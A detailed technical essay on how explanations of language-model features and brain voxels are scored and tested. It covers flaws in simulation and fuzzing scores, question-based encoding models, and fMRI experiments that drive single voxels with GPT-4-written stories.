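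Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If half of the matching test sentences contain "2001", the precision is 0.50. The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the simulator gets them right. The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If a share n of the corpus's excerpts contain it, the probability of that is:

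1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the probability is about 0.5%, and a half-wrong explanation can get a perfect score the other 99.5% of the time.

The same sampling can hide an omission in the explanation. If the neuron also responded to "pizza", but slightly less than to "2000", the top five excerpts might still all contain "2000", and the random five would rarely contain "pizza". Synthetic text written from the explanation would quickly expose the false claim about "2001" but not the omission of "pizza".

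Researchers still use this kind of sample. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) studied features of crosscoders, which are autoencoders trained on several sets of activations at once. GPT-4o judged each explanation on 10 top-activating examples and 15 random ones, and the average sensitivity and specificity were at least 88%. The explanations therefore separate strong activations from arbitrary text, but 15 random examples are too few to show whether an explanation also fits rare text that leaves the feature inactive.

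### Scores that need no explanation

A rule that ignores the explanation can match or beat some simulation scores. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 400 neurons from the OpenAI release, which lists each neuron's top excerpts first. A rule that predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts and none afterward had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations.

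Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, which flatters it, and nothing suggests that GPT-4 exploited the order. But the result shows how much of the score depends on distinguishing active excerpts from inactive ones. Chen separates that part from the part that depends on finding the right tokens:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within excerpts, and r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' averages. The quantity η is the square root of the share of the real activations' variance that lies between excerpts, and η̂ is the same quantity for the predictions. Predicting each excerpt's true average activation for every token in it would score η. For the 400 neurons, η averaged 0.288, which is also well above GPT-4's score.

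Another popular test, called fuzzing, has a similar weakness. A language model receives an excerpt with some tokens marked and judges whether they fit the explanation. Chen examined Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2 small. In 91.3% of the activating excerpts, the strongest activation was on the middle token, because the software had cropped the excerpts around that token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had an accuracy of 0.979, averaged over activating and non-activating excerpts, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

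Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks on non-activating excerpts were placed at random, the rule would score 0.880. Chen found no clear sign that the language models followed the shortcut, although only 16 test items per model could have revealed it. The shortcut is a bigger concern for models trained for the task. A small scorer trained on the cropped excerpts lost 63% of its score on naturally cut text. A scorer of the same design, trained without explanations, reached 83% of the original's score on held-out excerpts.

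To remove the position cue, Chen cut passages of web text at random points and ran the simulation test on 49 features. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers, achieved a correlation of 0.331 when given the right explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. An open simulator with eight billion parameters achieved 0.194 and 0.019, respectively. The comparison with shuffled explanations makes this the cleanest evidence that such explanations help predict activations token by token. A correlation of 0.331 still leaves almost 90% of the variation unexplained.

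### Results from newer models

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and language models now write much better explanations than GPT-4 did in 2023. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, used GPT-5 to explain features of three more recent open models. In their method, GPT-5 proposes four explanations of a feature, writes text to test each one, and accepts, rejects or revises it after seeing the activations. They compared these explanations with Neuronpedia's descriptions by measuring how often text written from a description activated the feature and how well the description predicted activations on held-out text.

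The table averages their results over four layers, with ten features per layer.

| Model | Generated text: Neuronpedia | Generated text: SAGE | Prediction: Neuronpedia | Prediction: SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Neuronpedia's descriptions predicted responses fairly well even though text written from them usually failed to activate the feature, as in the "2000 and 2001" example. One Qwen feature was described as "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but it responded to "can't" and not to "won't" or "don't". A simulator given this overly broad description would do well on excerpts full of "can't" and go wrong only where other contractions appeared.

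SAGE roughly doubled the success rate on generated text, which is unsurprising because it revises explanations using the same kind of test. The smaller gain in prediction is better evidence of improvement, since SAGE doesn't optimize for prediction directly.

Averages like these can stay similar while the scores of individual features vary a lot. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features per experiment in two open models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The mean simulation score for Pythia stayed between 0.567 and 0.705 across four corpora. They then repeated the scoring, changing one part of the procedure at a time, and calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is near 1 if each feature keeps its score and near 0 if a feature's scores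 are no more alike than those of different features.

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating examples | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the explanation | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The bottom row is reassuring because it suggests that the simulator responds to an explanation's meaning rather than its phrasing. The top row is less reassuring, because a feature's score on one draw of examples did not predict its score on the next. The ten highest-scoring features also overlapped between draws only about as much as expected by chance. If GPT-2's neurons behave similarly, many of the 1,700 explanations that scored above 0.8 did so by chance, which would help explain why the audit found them so mediocre.

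Unstable scores are a problem for anyone who uses them to decide which features to trust. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built a detector of AI-written text from features with readable descriptions. Their main filtered version kept only features that scored above 0.7. To score a feature, they sorted documents into bands by how strongly it responds, added a band of documents that leave it inactive, and had a Gemini model guess the band of each of 50 documents. The score is the rank correlation between the guessed and true bands. This test is better than the original in one respect, because a description has to account for weak and moderate responses as well as strong ones.

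A prediction can be wrong because of the feature rather than the explanation. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* measured how often a feature responds to new text that closely resembles its activating examples, and found low rates for some features that looked easy to interpret. If a feature responds to one sentence about tax law but not to a nearly identical one, no short phrase will predict its responses well.

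All these figures come from open models with at most about 20 billion parameters, so they can't show how well explanations predict the responses of units in the much larger models that companies now sell.

### Predicting a voxel from its explanation

Brain scans don't record a separate response to each token, so Singh and colleagues tested SASC's voxel explanations on stretches of speech. For each scan image in the three held-out stories, they took the words spoken between eight and two seconds earlier and used the Instructor embedding model to measure how close those words were in meaning to the voxel's explanation. They then compared these similarity scores with the voxel's recorded responses using a rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists and ignores the size of the differences.

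Across the 1,500 voxels, the mean correlation was 0.033, although the mean explanation score on synthetic text was 1.27. Singh and colleagues expected a low correlation because a short phrase may match very few of the words in three stories. They also note that published correlations for predicting voxels from language are often only 0.01 to 0.1. But these voxels were unusually easy to predict, and the full encoding models reached a mean correlation of 0.35 on them, more than ten times that of the phrases.

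The standard error was 0.002, so the result was more than 15 standard errors above zero. This probably overstates the certainty, since all the voxels come from three people who heard the same three stories, and a coincidence in one story could affect hundreds of voxels.

Among these voxels, the explanation score was almost uncorrelated with the encoding model's prediction error (r = 0.01). A high score on synthetic text therefore does not indicate that the encoding model predicts the voxel's response accurately.

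### How a score of 1.27 can go with a correlation of 0.03

The two results are compatible because a score measures how much the response changes when the topic is present, while a correlation also depends on how often the topic comes up. The following derivation is an illustration and doesn't come from the SASC paper.

Let s be the explanation score and σ_f the standard deviation of the module's response. Each stretch of text gets the label 1 if it contains the topic and 0 if it doesn't, and q is the share labeled 1.

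1. By the definition of the score, the module's mean response is sσ_f higher when the topic is present.
2. The covariance between the labels and the response is q(1 − q) times that difference, or q(1 − q)sσ_f.
3. The standard deviation of the labels is √(q(1 − q)).
4. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation.

correlation with the module = s × √(q(1 − q))

If the topic appears in 1% of the text, the square root is about 0.1, so a score of 1.27 gives a correlation of 0.13 between the topic and the module. If the module has a correlation of 0.35 with the voxel's response, and the topic is related to the voxel only through the module, then the topic's correlation with the voxel's response is the product of the two, about 0.04.

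| Share of text with the topic | Correlation with the module | Correlation with the voxel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 25% | 0.55 | 0.19 |

The calculation assumes that ordinary text on the topic excites the module as much as the helper model's phrases do, and that other ordinary text excites it as much as the unrelated phrases do. It also assumes that σ_f is the same for stories as for isolated n-grams, and that a perfect reader decides whether the topic is present. Ordinary text usually expresses a topic less strongly than a phrase written to display it, so real correlations should tend to be lower. SASC's test also used a rank correlation, and an embedding distance instead of yes-or-no labels. The 1% is an assumed figure too. The calculated 0.04 is therefore close to the measured 0.033 partly by luck.

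The formula agrees with the earlier result that a perfect explanation of a module that is either on or off scores 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of text that activates the module. With a perfect explanation, the topic is present exactly when the module is on, so q equals p and the correlation is 1. Converting scores to correlations would make different modules comparable, but a researcher would first have to label ordinary text to find q.

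A topic that appears in 1% of the text also gives very little data. If the three test stories are average in length for the collection, they produce about 1,200 images, and the topic would affect roughly a dozen of them. Chance alone would move one voxel's correlation by about 0.03 in either direction, or by more because consecutive images are similar. Held-out stories can therefore show that SASC's explanations have some predictive value on average, but not which ones are right. Text written to focus on a topic, as in GCT, raises q and makes the effect easier to measure.

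The correlation of 0.13 with the module, when squared, shows that an explanation with a respectable score could account for under 2% of the variation in the module's response to stories. Such an explanation can correctly identify what excites the module most while leaving nearly everything else about the module unexplained.

### Encoding models made of questions

One way to explain more of the response is to use several phrases together. Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, did this with question-answering encoding models, whose features are answers to yes-or-no questions about the text. They built the models in four steps:

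1. They turned theories about the brain into questions. The theory that some areas respond selectively to language about time becomes "Does the input mention time?" They wrote many questions by hand and had GPT-4 add more, some of them modeled on SASC's voxel explanations, for a total of 606.
2. Several language models answered every question for each ten-word stretch in the 20 hours of stories.
3. For each voxel, a regression found the weighted sum of the answers that best predicted the recorded response.
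4. A selection procedure kept the questions that were consistently useful and reduced the 606 to 35.

The 35 questions cover subjects such as touch, space, numbers, planning, communication, and beliefs or values. A large weight on a question is easy to interpret. For example, if a voxel's response rises when the answer to "Does the input mention a specific location?" is yes, the weight on that question will tend to be high.

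The 35-question model had a mean test correlation of 0.097, 13.9% better than an older readable model with 985 features based on individual words. It also beat a black-box model built on LLaMA's internal numbers by 12% on average, in a comparison that included five people whose scans weren't used to choose the questions. When trained on only five stories (about 75 minutes), it beat the best alternative by a wider margin, 43%. This is expected because a model with few features needs less data, and it could matter for studies that can't keep people in a scanner for 20 hours.

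The 12% lead depends on which black-box model is used for comparison. Antonello and colleagues report a mean correlation of 0.132 for their LLaMA encoding models in the same three people whose scans gave the 0.097. The two studies may differ in the version of LLaMA, the amount of context it received or how they averaged over voxels, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But it remains unclear whether 35 questions would beat the best LLaMA model fitted to these scans.

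Question-answering models require a lot of computation because a language model has to answer every question about every stretch of text. Twenty hours of stories contain about 200,000 words, so asking 606 questions at each word takes more than 100 million answers. The final 35 questions take about seven million. Singh and colleagues note that a smaller model could learn to answer all the questions at once. Interpreting the weights also depends on accurate answers. If the language model misjudges what counts as a location, the weight on that question is misleading.

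### Recordings from the surface of the brain

A list of questions chosen from fMRI data might reflect the peculiarities of blood-flow measurements. To check this, Singh and colleagues applied the same 35 questions to electrocorticography (ECoG), which records electrical activity from electrodes placed directly on the brain. The recordings came from 1,268 electrodes across nine people who listened to the same 30-minute podcast.

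ECoG tracks brain activity much more closely in time than fMRI, so the language models answered each question three times for every word, once with the word alone, once with 1.5 seconds of context and once with three seconds. This gave 105 features, to which the team added measurements of the sound itself. At the 166 best-predicted electrodes, the combined model roughly matched a black-box model based on GPT-2 XL at many time lags, and it did better than simpler models based on sound, grammar or individual words.

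The match is impressive given that the questions were selected on a different kind of recording. But the GPT-2 XL model apparently had no sound measurements, so some of the question model's performance may come from those measurements rather than the questions.

ECoG and fMRI also gave somewhat similar maps of where each question matters. The weights in the two maps were positively correlated overall, and more strongly at the best-predicted electrodes. For a few questions, including whether the text describes a journey, the correlation was negative. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the small number of electrodes over the relevant areas.

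### Do the maps hold up?

The weights for one question across all voxels form a map of where the brain responds to the question's subject. The map for locations, for example, has high values in three regions that neuroscientists already associate with places. Singh and colleagues compared the maps with three other sources.

| Compared with | Voxels | Mean correlation | Result by question |
|---|---|---|---|
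| Neurosynth, an automated summary of published brain scans | Best-predicted 10% | 0.17 | 26 of 27 positive |
| GCT responses in one person | Whole cortex | 0.16 | 33 of 35 positive |
| GCT responses in the same person | Best-predicted 1% | 0.43 | 8 of 35 statistically significant |
| Maps from the other two people | Whole cortex | 0.30 | All 35 statistically significant |

The Neurosynth comparison is the weakest of these. Neurosynth links brain locations to keywords in the abstracts of papers, and the keywords often match the questions poorly. For example, the keyword "time" may come from experiments on timing a movement, which have little to do with stories that mention the time. We would therefore expect a low correlation even if both maps were accurate.

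For the GCT comparison, the team used about two hours of synthetic stories in which each paragraph emphasized the subject of one question. They measured one person's average response to each paragraph and compared it with the weights learned from ordinary stories. When a question was similar enough to an explanation already tested with GCT, they reused the earlier scans.

The new stories are an important check because they break up some of the coincidences in the original ones. The correlation across the whole cortex is low partly because most of the cortex is hard to predict from language. It rises to 0.43 in the best-predicted 1% (943 voxels), but even there the agreement is statistically significant for only eight questions.

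Perfect agreement would be surprising, because a regression weight estimates the effect of mentioning a location when the other 34 answers stay the same. But a paragraph about locations also describes scenes, movement and physical surroundings, so the response to it combines the effects of several questions.

Agreement between people is the most consistent result, and it was highest for questions about communication and visual description. It shows that the maps aren't just noise from individual scans. But all three people heard the same stories, so a coincidence in the stories could produce the same misleading weight in each of them.

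### One question per voxel

GCT and SASC attach a single phrase to each voxel, so it matters how much one question can predict by itself. To look for polysemantic voxels, Antonello and colleagues used the training stories to choose the best of the 606 questions for each voxel. The table shows the results of this test for each participant.

| Participant | Best single question | Full model | Single question as a share of full model | Voxels where the full model did better |
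|---|---|---|---|---|
| S01 | 0.029 | 0.057 | 51% | 70% |
| S02 | 0.060 | 0.123 | 49% | 82% |
| S03 | 0.062 | 0.133 | 47% | 85% |

The average correlation is about 0.050 for single questions and 0.104 for the full model. The paper gives the single-question average as 0.056, which doesn't match its own rows, but "about half" is right for each person. The variation a model explains is the square of its correlation, so single questions explain about a quarter as much as the full model.

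Half is still far more than in SASC's own test, where its phrases reached less than a tenth of the full model's correlation. The two tests used different voxels and different kinds of correlation, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation. The best question was chosen for how well it predicted a voxel's response to all the training stories, whereas SASC wrote its phrase from only the top 50 n-grams. A language model also read the text to answer the question, while SASC's test relied on the distance between two embeddings. Some of SASC's poor result may therefore come from the test rather than the phrases. Turning SASC's explanations into yes-or-no questions would test them more fairly.

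### Prediction and understanding

In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2021), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argued that a model may become more accurate while giving scientists less understanding of the brain. Encoding models built on LLaMA fit this description well because their predictions are accurate but their weights are unreadable.

Both the GCT paper and the question-answering paper cite this criticism. The question-answering models are a counterexample. If 35 readable questions predict brain responses as well as thousands of unlabeled numbers, scientists don't have to give up understanding for accuracy, at least for this kind of data. Writing theories as questions also makes it possible to find evidence against them, because a question that doesn't help predict any voxel drops out of the model.

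The models can also add to understanding by correcting what experts believe. Singh and colleagues asked researchers to rate how important each of the 35 questions would be for predicting brain responses, and received 12 replies. The experts' ranking correlated only 0.31 with the actual ranking (p = 0.071). Questions about technical terminology and cultural references mattered much more than the experts had expected. The survey is only suggestive because it had so few replies.

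Accuracy and brevity still conflict despite the counterexample. Thirty-five weights per voxel are readable but hardly concise, and cutting them to one question halves the correlation. The 35 questions also may not be the only good set. Their subjects overlap in ordinary stories, so a different list might predict equally well and lead to a different explanation of the same voxel. Stability selection makes the choice less arbitrary, but it can't distinguish between two questions that nearly always have the same answer.

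A readable feature doesn't necessarily cause the response it predicts. If cooking and family appear together in the stories, a question about food could get a high weight even if the brain is responding to family. The same overlap could mislead a LLaMA-based model. More stories of the same kind would repeat the overlap, so separating the two explanations requires text in which somebody cooks alone.

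## Testing explanations of single voxels in the scanner

Antonello urges researchers to supplement encoding models with experiments that test causes directly. For language, that means controlling the text. If researchers decide when a story turns to cooking, and a voxel's response rises each time, something in those paragraphs caused the rise, though not necessarily the cooking.

### Driving the language network without explanations

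Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, used an encoding model to pick text that raises or lowers the response of the brain's language network. They treated this network, a group of frontal and temporal regions on the left side of the brain, as a single unit. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in a scanner, and the researchers fitted a ridge regression to predict the network's average response from the internal activations of GPT-2 XL. On held-out sentences, the predictions correlated at 0.38 with the measured responses, and noise limits even a perfect model to about 0.56.

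They ran about 1.8 million sentences from nine collections of text through this model and kept the 250 with the highest predictions and the 250 with the lowest. Three new people read these sentences, mixed in with the original 1,000. Compared with the original sentences, the BOLD response was 85.7% higher for the high-prediction sentences and 97.5% lower for the low-prediction ones. When four more people read the sentences in blocks of a single type, the differences shrank to 12.9% and 56.6%. The direction of the effect was the same in both experiments, but its size evidently depends a lot on the design.

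None of this required an explanation, and Tuckute and colleagues looked only afterward for what distinguished the sentences predicted to produce high responses, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will.", from those predicted to produce low ones, such as "We were sitting on the couch." They collected ratings of ten properties from 3,600 people and used GPT-2 XL to measure how predictable each sentence was. Sentences that were less predictable, less grammatical or less plausible tended to produce a higher response, with correlations of about 0.3 each. Because this account comes from responses that the researchers had already recorded, their success in driving responses is evidence for the encoding model and only indirectly for the account.

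GCT reverses the order by starting with an explanation and having a language model write text from it, so a higher response counts in favor of the explanation. It also has a much smaller target, a single voxel. An advantage of the earlier design is that Tuckute and colleagues tested their sentences on people whose scans they had not used for fitting. GCT has to return to the same three people because each voxel model is specific to one brain.

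### From 500 voxels to 17 paragraphs

For each person, Antonello and colleagues went through six steps.

1. Pick 500 well-predicted voxels. For variety, they reduced the weights of each voxel's model to four numbers that capture the main differences between voxels, then sampled evenly across the range of those numbers. A rare kind of voxel therefore had about as good a chance of selection as a common one.
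2. Run SASC on each voxel's LLaMA-based encoding model to get an explanation.
3. Calculate a stability score for each voxel. This involves running every unique n-gram from the stories through two encoding models of the voxel, one built on LLaMA and one on OPT, and correlating the two sets of predictions. Keep the 40 voxels with the highest scores.
4. Choose 17 of the 40 by hand so that the explanations are diverse. Seventeen paragraphs make a story about as long as the ones used to fit the models.
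5. Have GPT-4 write stories in which each paragraph focuses on one explanation.
6. Scan the person again while they read the stories.

GPT-4 wrote the stories in a chat, one paragraph per request. The default prompt is for the opening of a long, coherent story about the first explanation, containing several words related to it, with key n-grams for the voxel given as examples. Each later request is for a paragraph about another explanation that stays consistent with the story so far. A connected story is more practical than a list of sentences because people in a scanner have to stay attentive.

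The researchers checked each paragraph in two ways before scanning. They used a language model to judge what share of its trigrams were relevant to its explanation, and the voxel's encoding model to predict the response to it. They generated eight stories per person and kept the best six for S02 and the best two each for S01 and S03. Much of the detailed evidence comes from S02 because S02 was the pilot participant.

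The outcome measure is the driving score. If m(v, j) is the average response of voxel v during the paragraph written for voxel j, and there are n paragraphs, then:

driving score of v = m(v, v) − (1/(n − 1)) × Σ m(v, j), summed over every j except v

Every paragraph serves as the driving paragraph for one voxel and as part of the baseline for the other 16, so any effect it has equally on all 17 voxels cancels out of the average driving score. Suppose one paragraph is unusually gripping and raises every voxel's response by a. Its own voxel's driving score rises by a, and each of the other 16 scores falls by a/16, so the changes sum to zero. The strangeness that drove the language network in the study by Tuckute and colleagues would also cancel if it affected all the voxels equally.

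The baseline also makes the test harder for some voxels. In S02, the voxels explained as directions, measurements and locations tended to respond to one another's paragraphs. The voxels for communication and emotional expression also tended to respond to each other's. A voxel that responds to locations will have a lower driving score if the baseline includes a paragraph full of directions. Antonello and colleagues expected this overlap and warn against treating the explanations as one-to-one labels.

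### Forty-one of 51 voxels

Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more to their own paragraph than to the others. The average driving score was 0.198, meaning the response was about a fifth of a standard deviation higher in each two-second image. A permutation test, which compares the real result with results from randomly shuffled data, gave p = 0.020 for S01, p < 0.00001 for S02 and p = 0.009 for S03.

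Head movement and the number of stories may account for much of the difference between people. S01 moved by an average of 0.273 mm from one image to the next, compared with 0.108 mm for S02 and 0.102 mm for S03. Movement exceeded 0.5 mm in about 9% of S01's images and in none of S02's or S03's. S02 read three times as many stories as either of the others, so noise had more chance to average out.

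The p-values apply to each person's average, not to individual voxels. A useless explanation would still have about an even chance of a positive driving score, so with ten failures, about ten of the 41 successes were probably luck. That would leave about 31 of the 51 explanations that work, or 61%. This estimate is a little low because it assumes that good explanations never fail through noise, and some probably did, with only two stories for two of the participants.

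Results for individual voxels are available only for S02. Fourteen of that person's 17 driving scores were positive, and all 17 averaged 0.26. By subtraction, 27 of the other 34 voxels had positive scores, and all 34 averaged about 0.17 if every voxel counts equally. The table shows some of S02's best and worst results, with the scores the encoding models predicted. For these predictions, the researchers cut off any value more than two standard deviations from zero.

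| Explanation | Predicted driving score | Observed driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 1.71 | 0.79 |
| Food preparation | 1.06 | 0.60 |
| Communication | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Locations | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| Emotional expression | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Birthdays | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Death | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Hair and clothing | 1.28 | −0.10 |
| Emotion | 0.27 | −0.11 |
| Surprise | 1.00 | −0.14 |

The best results are mostly for subjects with a distinctive vocabulary. A paragraph about measurements contains numbers and units, and one about food preparation contains ingredients and cooking verbs. "Surprise" and "emotion" are harder to confine to one paragraph, because any story with a plot has some of both throughout. The voxel for hair and clothing also failed, so a concrete subject isn't enough.

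The food result is the most satisfying of these because the explanation was still in doubt based on the encoding model alone. When S02 read new text about preparing food, the response was 0.60 standard deviations higher, one of the largest effects in the experiment.

### What selection does to the count

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes how careless statistics can badly mislead brain-scan studies. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the emotional content of the photographs, because it tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. Other studies reported correlations between brain and behavior that were much too large, partly because their analyses weren't independent.

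GCT mostly avoids these two problems. Antonello and colleagues corrected their p-values for multiple tests, and they chose the 51 voxels before collecting the new scans, so chance responses in those scans couldn't affect the selection. They also seem to have chosen the stories using checks made before scanning. The 41 successes are therefore a fair result for these voxels and stories.

The results for the 17 tested voxels are a poor guide to other voxels. The 500 voxels per person came from the best-predicted 40% of cortex, and the 17 were chosen by hand from the 40 most stable of those 500. Stability turned out to be the best predictor of success, so the other 460 explanations per person would presumably do worse, though nobody knows by how much. Choosing by hand adds some uncertainty too. The aim was variety, but the person choosing may also prefer explanations that sound sensible or would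 suit a story. Scanning a random sample of the 500 in the same way would give the success rate that a user of the method most needs.

Selection also helps explain why the predictions in the table are so much higher than the observed scores. The researchers derived each voxel's explanation from the n-grams with the model's highest predictions, then used the same model to help choose among the candidate explanations and to check the finished paragraphs. Each step favors text for which the model's predictions are too high.

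### How large could the effect have been?

A driving score of 0.198 is hard to judge without knowing the highest possible score. Voxel responses are noisy and limited in size, so Antonello and colleagues estimated a ceiling for each of S02's voxels.

The first ingredient is r_EM, the correlation between the encoding model's predictions and the voxel's responses to the new stories. Noise in the scans lowers this correlation even if the model is perfect. To correct for it, the researchers used r_s, the reliability of the voxel's response to a single presentation of a story, which they estimated from ten presentations of one ordinary story. If a share r_s of the variance in a voxel's response is repeatable signal and the rest is noise, then a prediction's correlation with the measured response equals its correlation with the signal times √r_s. Dividing by √r_s recovers the correlation with the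 signal:

corrected correlation = r_EM / √r_s

ceiling = corrected correlation × predicted driving score

The voxel explained as "locations" has an r_EM of 0.38 and an r_s of 0.21. The square root of 0.21 is about 0.46, so the corrected correlation is 0.38/0.46, or 0.83. The predicted driving score is 1.08, which gives a ceiling of 0.83 × 1.08, or 0.90. The observed driving score was 0.46, about half the ceiling.

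The predicted score needs adjustment first because the encoding model overestimates responses. Features with large weights in the model are far denser in a paragraph written around one subject than in an ordinary story, and some predictions exceeded ten standard deviations, far above real responses. Antonello and colleagues clipped the predictions before averaging them, and the average result for the 17 voxels depends on the threshold they chose.

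| Largest prediction allowed | Reason for the limit | Average ceiling | Observed average as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 99th percentile of real responses | 0.53 | 49% |
| 3 standard deviations | 99.8th percentile of real responses | 0.71 | 37% |
| 4 standard deviations | Largest response in a single session | 0.83 | 32% |
| No limit | | 0.95 | 28% |

So the stories achieved between about a quarter and a half of the ceiling estimated from the models. By that standard, S02's average of 0.26 looks respectable, but the ceiling is a rough estimate and fails for some individual voxels. The corrected correlations for food preparation and communication are 1.17 and 1.22, although no correlation can exceed 1. Both voxels have an r_s below 0.1, and dividing by the square root of such a small and uncertain number can produce almost any value. With predictions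 clipped at two standard deviations, four voxels also scored above their ceilings. The voxel for negativity, for example, scored 0.20 with a ceiling of 0.03.

The ceiling also depends partly on the result it is used to interpret. Antonello and colleagues calculated r_EM from the same new scans as the driving score, so when a voxel fails to respond as predicted, its r_EM and its ceiling both fall. The "time" voxel has an r_EM of only 0.08, which reduces its predicted score of 1.73 to a ceiling of 0.32. Its observed score of 0.16 then looks like half of the possible effect. If the voxel could have responded as strongly as predicted and the explanation was poor, this ceiling makes the explanation look better than it is.

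The GCT paper describes the ceiling as between 0.4 and 0.7 for most voxels. Even at the tightest limit, only seven of S02's 17 voxels fall in that range. The other ten range from 0.03 to 1.24.

### Why some explanations failed

An explanation can fail in the scanner because GPT-4 wrote off-topic text, because the explanation doesn't describe the encoding model, or because the encoding model doesn't describe the voxel. The checks before scanning help distinguish these causes.

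Off-topic writing seems unlikely to explain the differences in driving score. The driving paragraphs matched their explanations well, and how closely they matched had little relation to the score. The relation may be weak partly because nearly all the paragraphs matched, which left little variation to compare with the score.

The explanations also mostly described the encoding models correctly. Each voxel's model usually predicted a high response to text written from that voxel's explanation, and the models of voxels with similar explanations predicted some response to it as well. For "surprise", the model predicted a strong response to the surprise paragraphs, but the voxel responded slightly less to them than to the rest of the story.

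That leaves the encoding models. Antonello and colleagues conclude that an explanation's accuracy is closely related to how predictive and stable the model behind it is. In S02, voxels whose models predicted the new responses more accurately tended to have higher driving scores (r = 0.5), as did voxels with higher predicted driving scores (r = 0.67). Across all three people, the size of the predicted effect was a good guide to the real one for only two. The strongest predictor of success was the stability score.

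This makes sense because LLaMA and OPT represent text differently. If two encoding models built on them agree about which n-grams excite a voxel, the agreement probably comes from the brain data. If they disagree, at least one reflects a quirk of its language model. The result is also stronger than it appears, because all 51 voxels were among the most stable, and differences within such a narrow range usually predict very little.

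Agreement between the two models can't rule out every mistake, because the researchers fitted both to the same scans of a person hearing stories. A coincidence in those stories, such as cooking that always involves family, would cause the same error in both models and leave the stability score high. Checking for that error would require a second set of stories without the coincidence, perhaps fiction or news reports.

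The stability score is still the most useful part of GCT for a researcher who wants to explain voxels without more scanning. It needs only computing time and, unlike SASC's explanation score, has a demonstrated relation to brain responses.

### Changing the prompt, the medium and the voxel

Driving scores varied a lot between stories, even for one person, and some of this variation comes from the prompt. The researchers tried an alternative prompt that changed three features at once, asking for an interesting story in the first person with a plot and characters. In S02's six stories, the default prompt produced noticeably higher driving scores. It's hard to say why, because the features changed together. A plot may dilute each paragraph's subject, or first-person narration may bring in emotions and relationships that raise the baseline response. A low driving score may therefore reflect the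 story as much as the explanation.

The participants had listened to the stories used to fit the models but read the new ones. To test whether this mattered, Antonello and colleagues played S02 five of the new stories, read aloud by a commercial text-to-speech system. The driving scores were slightly lower but still significantly above zero on average (p < 0.01). They suspect that the artificial voice, which sometimes sounded unnatural, caused the drop. The change from listening to reading strengthens the main result because it removes the speaker's voice. A storyteller might slow down or sound warmer when describing a meal, and a voxel that responded to the tone would not be expected to respond to printed text.

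The effects also stayed within their paragraphs. The blood response lags by several seconds, so a voxel's response could have carried over into the next paragraph, but in S02 the average response during neighboring paragraphs was 0.119 standard deviations below the baseline.

Another test used pairs of voxels with unrelated explanations. The first paragraph focused on one explanation, the second combined both, and the third focused on the other. Each voxel generally responded when the text covered its own explanation, whether alone or with the other. Antonello and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations aren't merely correlated with whatever drives the voxels.

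That goes further than the test allows. Mixing food with an unrelated subject shows that the response to food persists when the text also covers something else. It doesn't remove the things that naturally go with food, such as family kitchens, which GPT-4 may include as readily as human storytellers do. The test makes it less likely that a voxel depends on the general setting of a paragraph, but it can't separate a response to cooking from a response to the things that usually appear with it.

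A final comparison used the older readable encoding model with 985 word-based features. Its weights for a word such as "cook" form a map of the cortex. For S02, the map for "cook" had a correlation of 0.43 with the responses to the food-preparation paragraphs, and the average over 12 matched pairs was 0.25 (p = 0.014). The correlation for "surprise" was only 0.08, consistent with its failure in the single-voxel test. For S03, who read two stories instead of six, the average was 0.09 and could easily be chance (p = 0.21), although the pair for agreement had a correlation of 0.71. Both kinds of model learned from the same original stories, so the comparison is a better test of whether the new responses are orderly than of whether the explanations are right.

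### The phrase or the words

The experiment doesn't support Microsoft Research's claim that a targeted region lights up only if the explanation is correct. GPT-4 received some of the voxel's own key n-grams along with the explanation, so a driving paragraph contains words chosen because the encoding model responds to them. The paragraph could therefore raise the response even if the explanation summarizes those words badly.

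Suppose a voxel responds to number words and to nothing else about measuring. Its top n-grams might include "fifty feet" and "ten inches", and SASC would explain it as "measurements". GPT-4 would then write a paragraph about a carpenter that included both phrases, and the voxel would respond. The explanation would pass the test, even though the voxel would not respond to a sentence about measuring that has no number words, such as one about a plank too short to cross a stream.

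In the scans, the voxel's response rose after the usual six-second delay when a key n-gram appeared in a story (p = 0.009). Antonello and colleagues cite the timing as confirmation that the text caused the effect, and it is good evidence of that. But the timing would be the same if the individual words alone caused the response.

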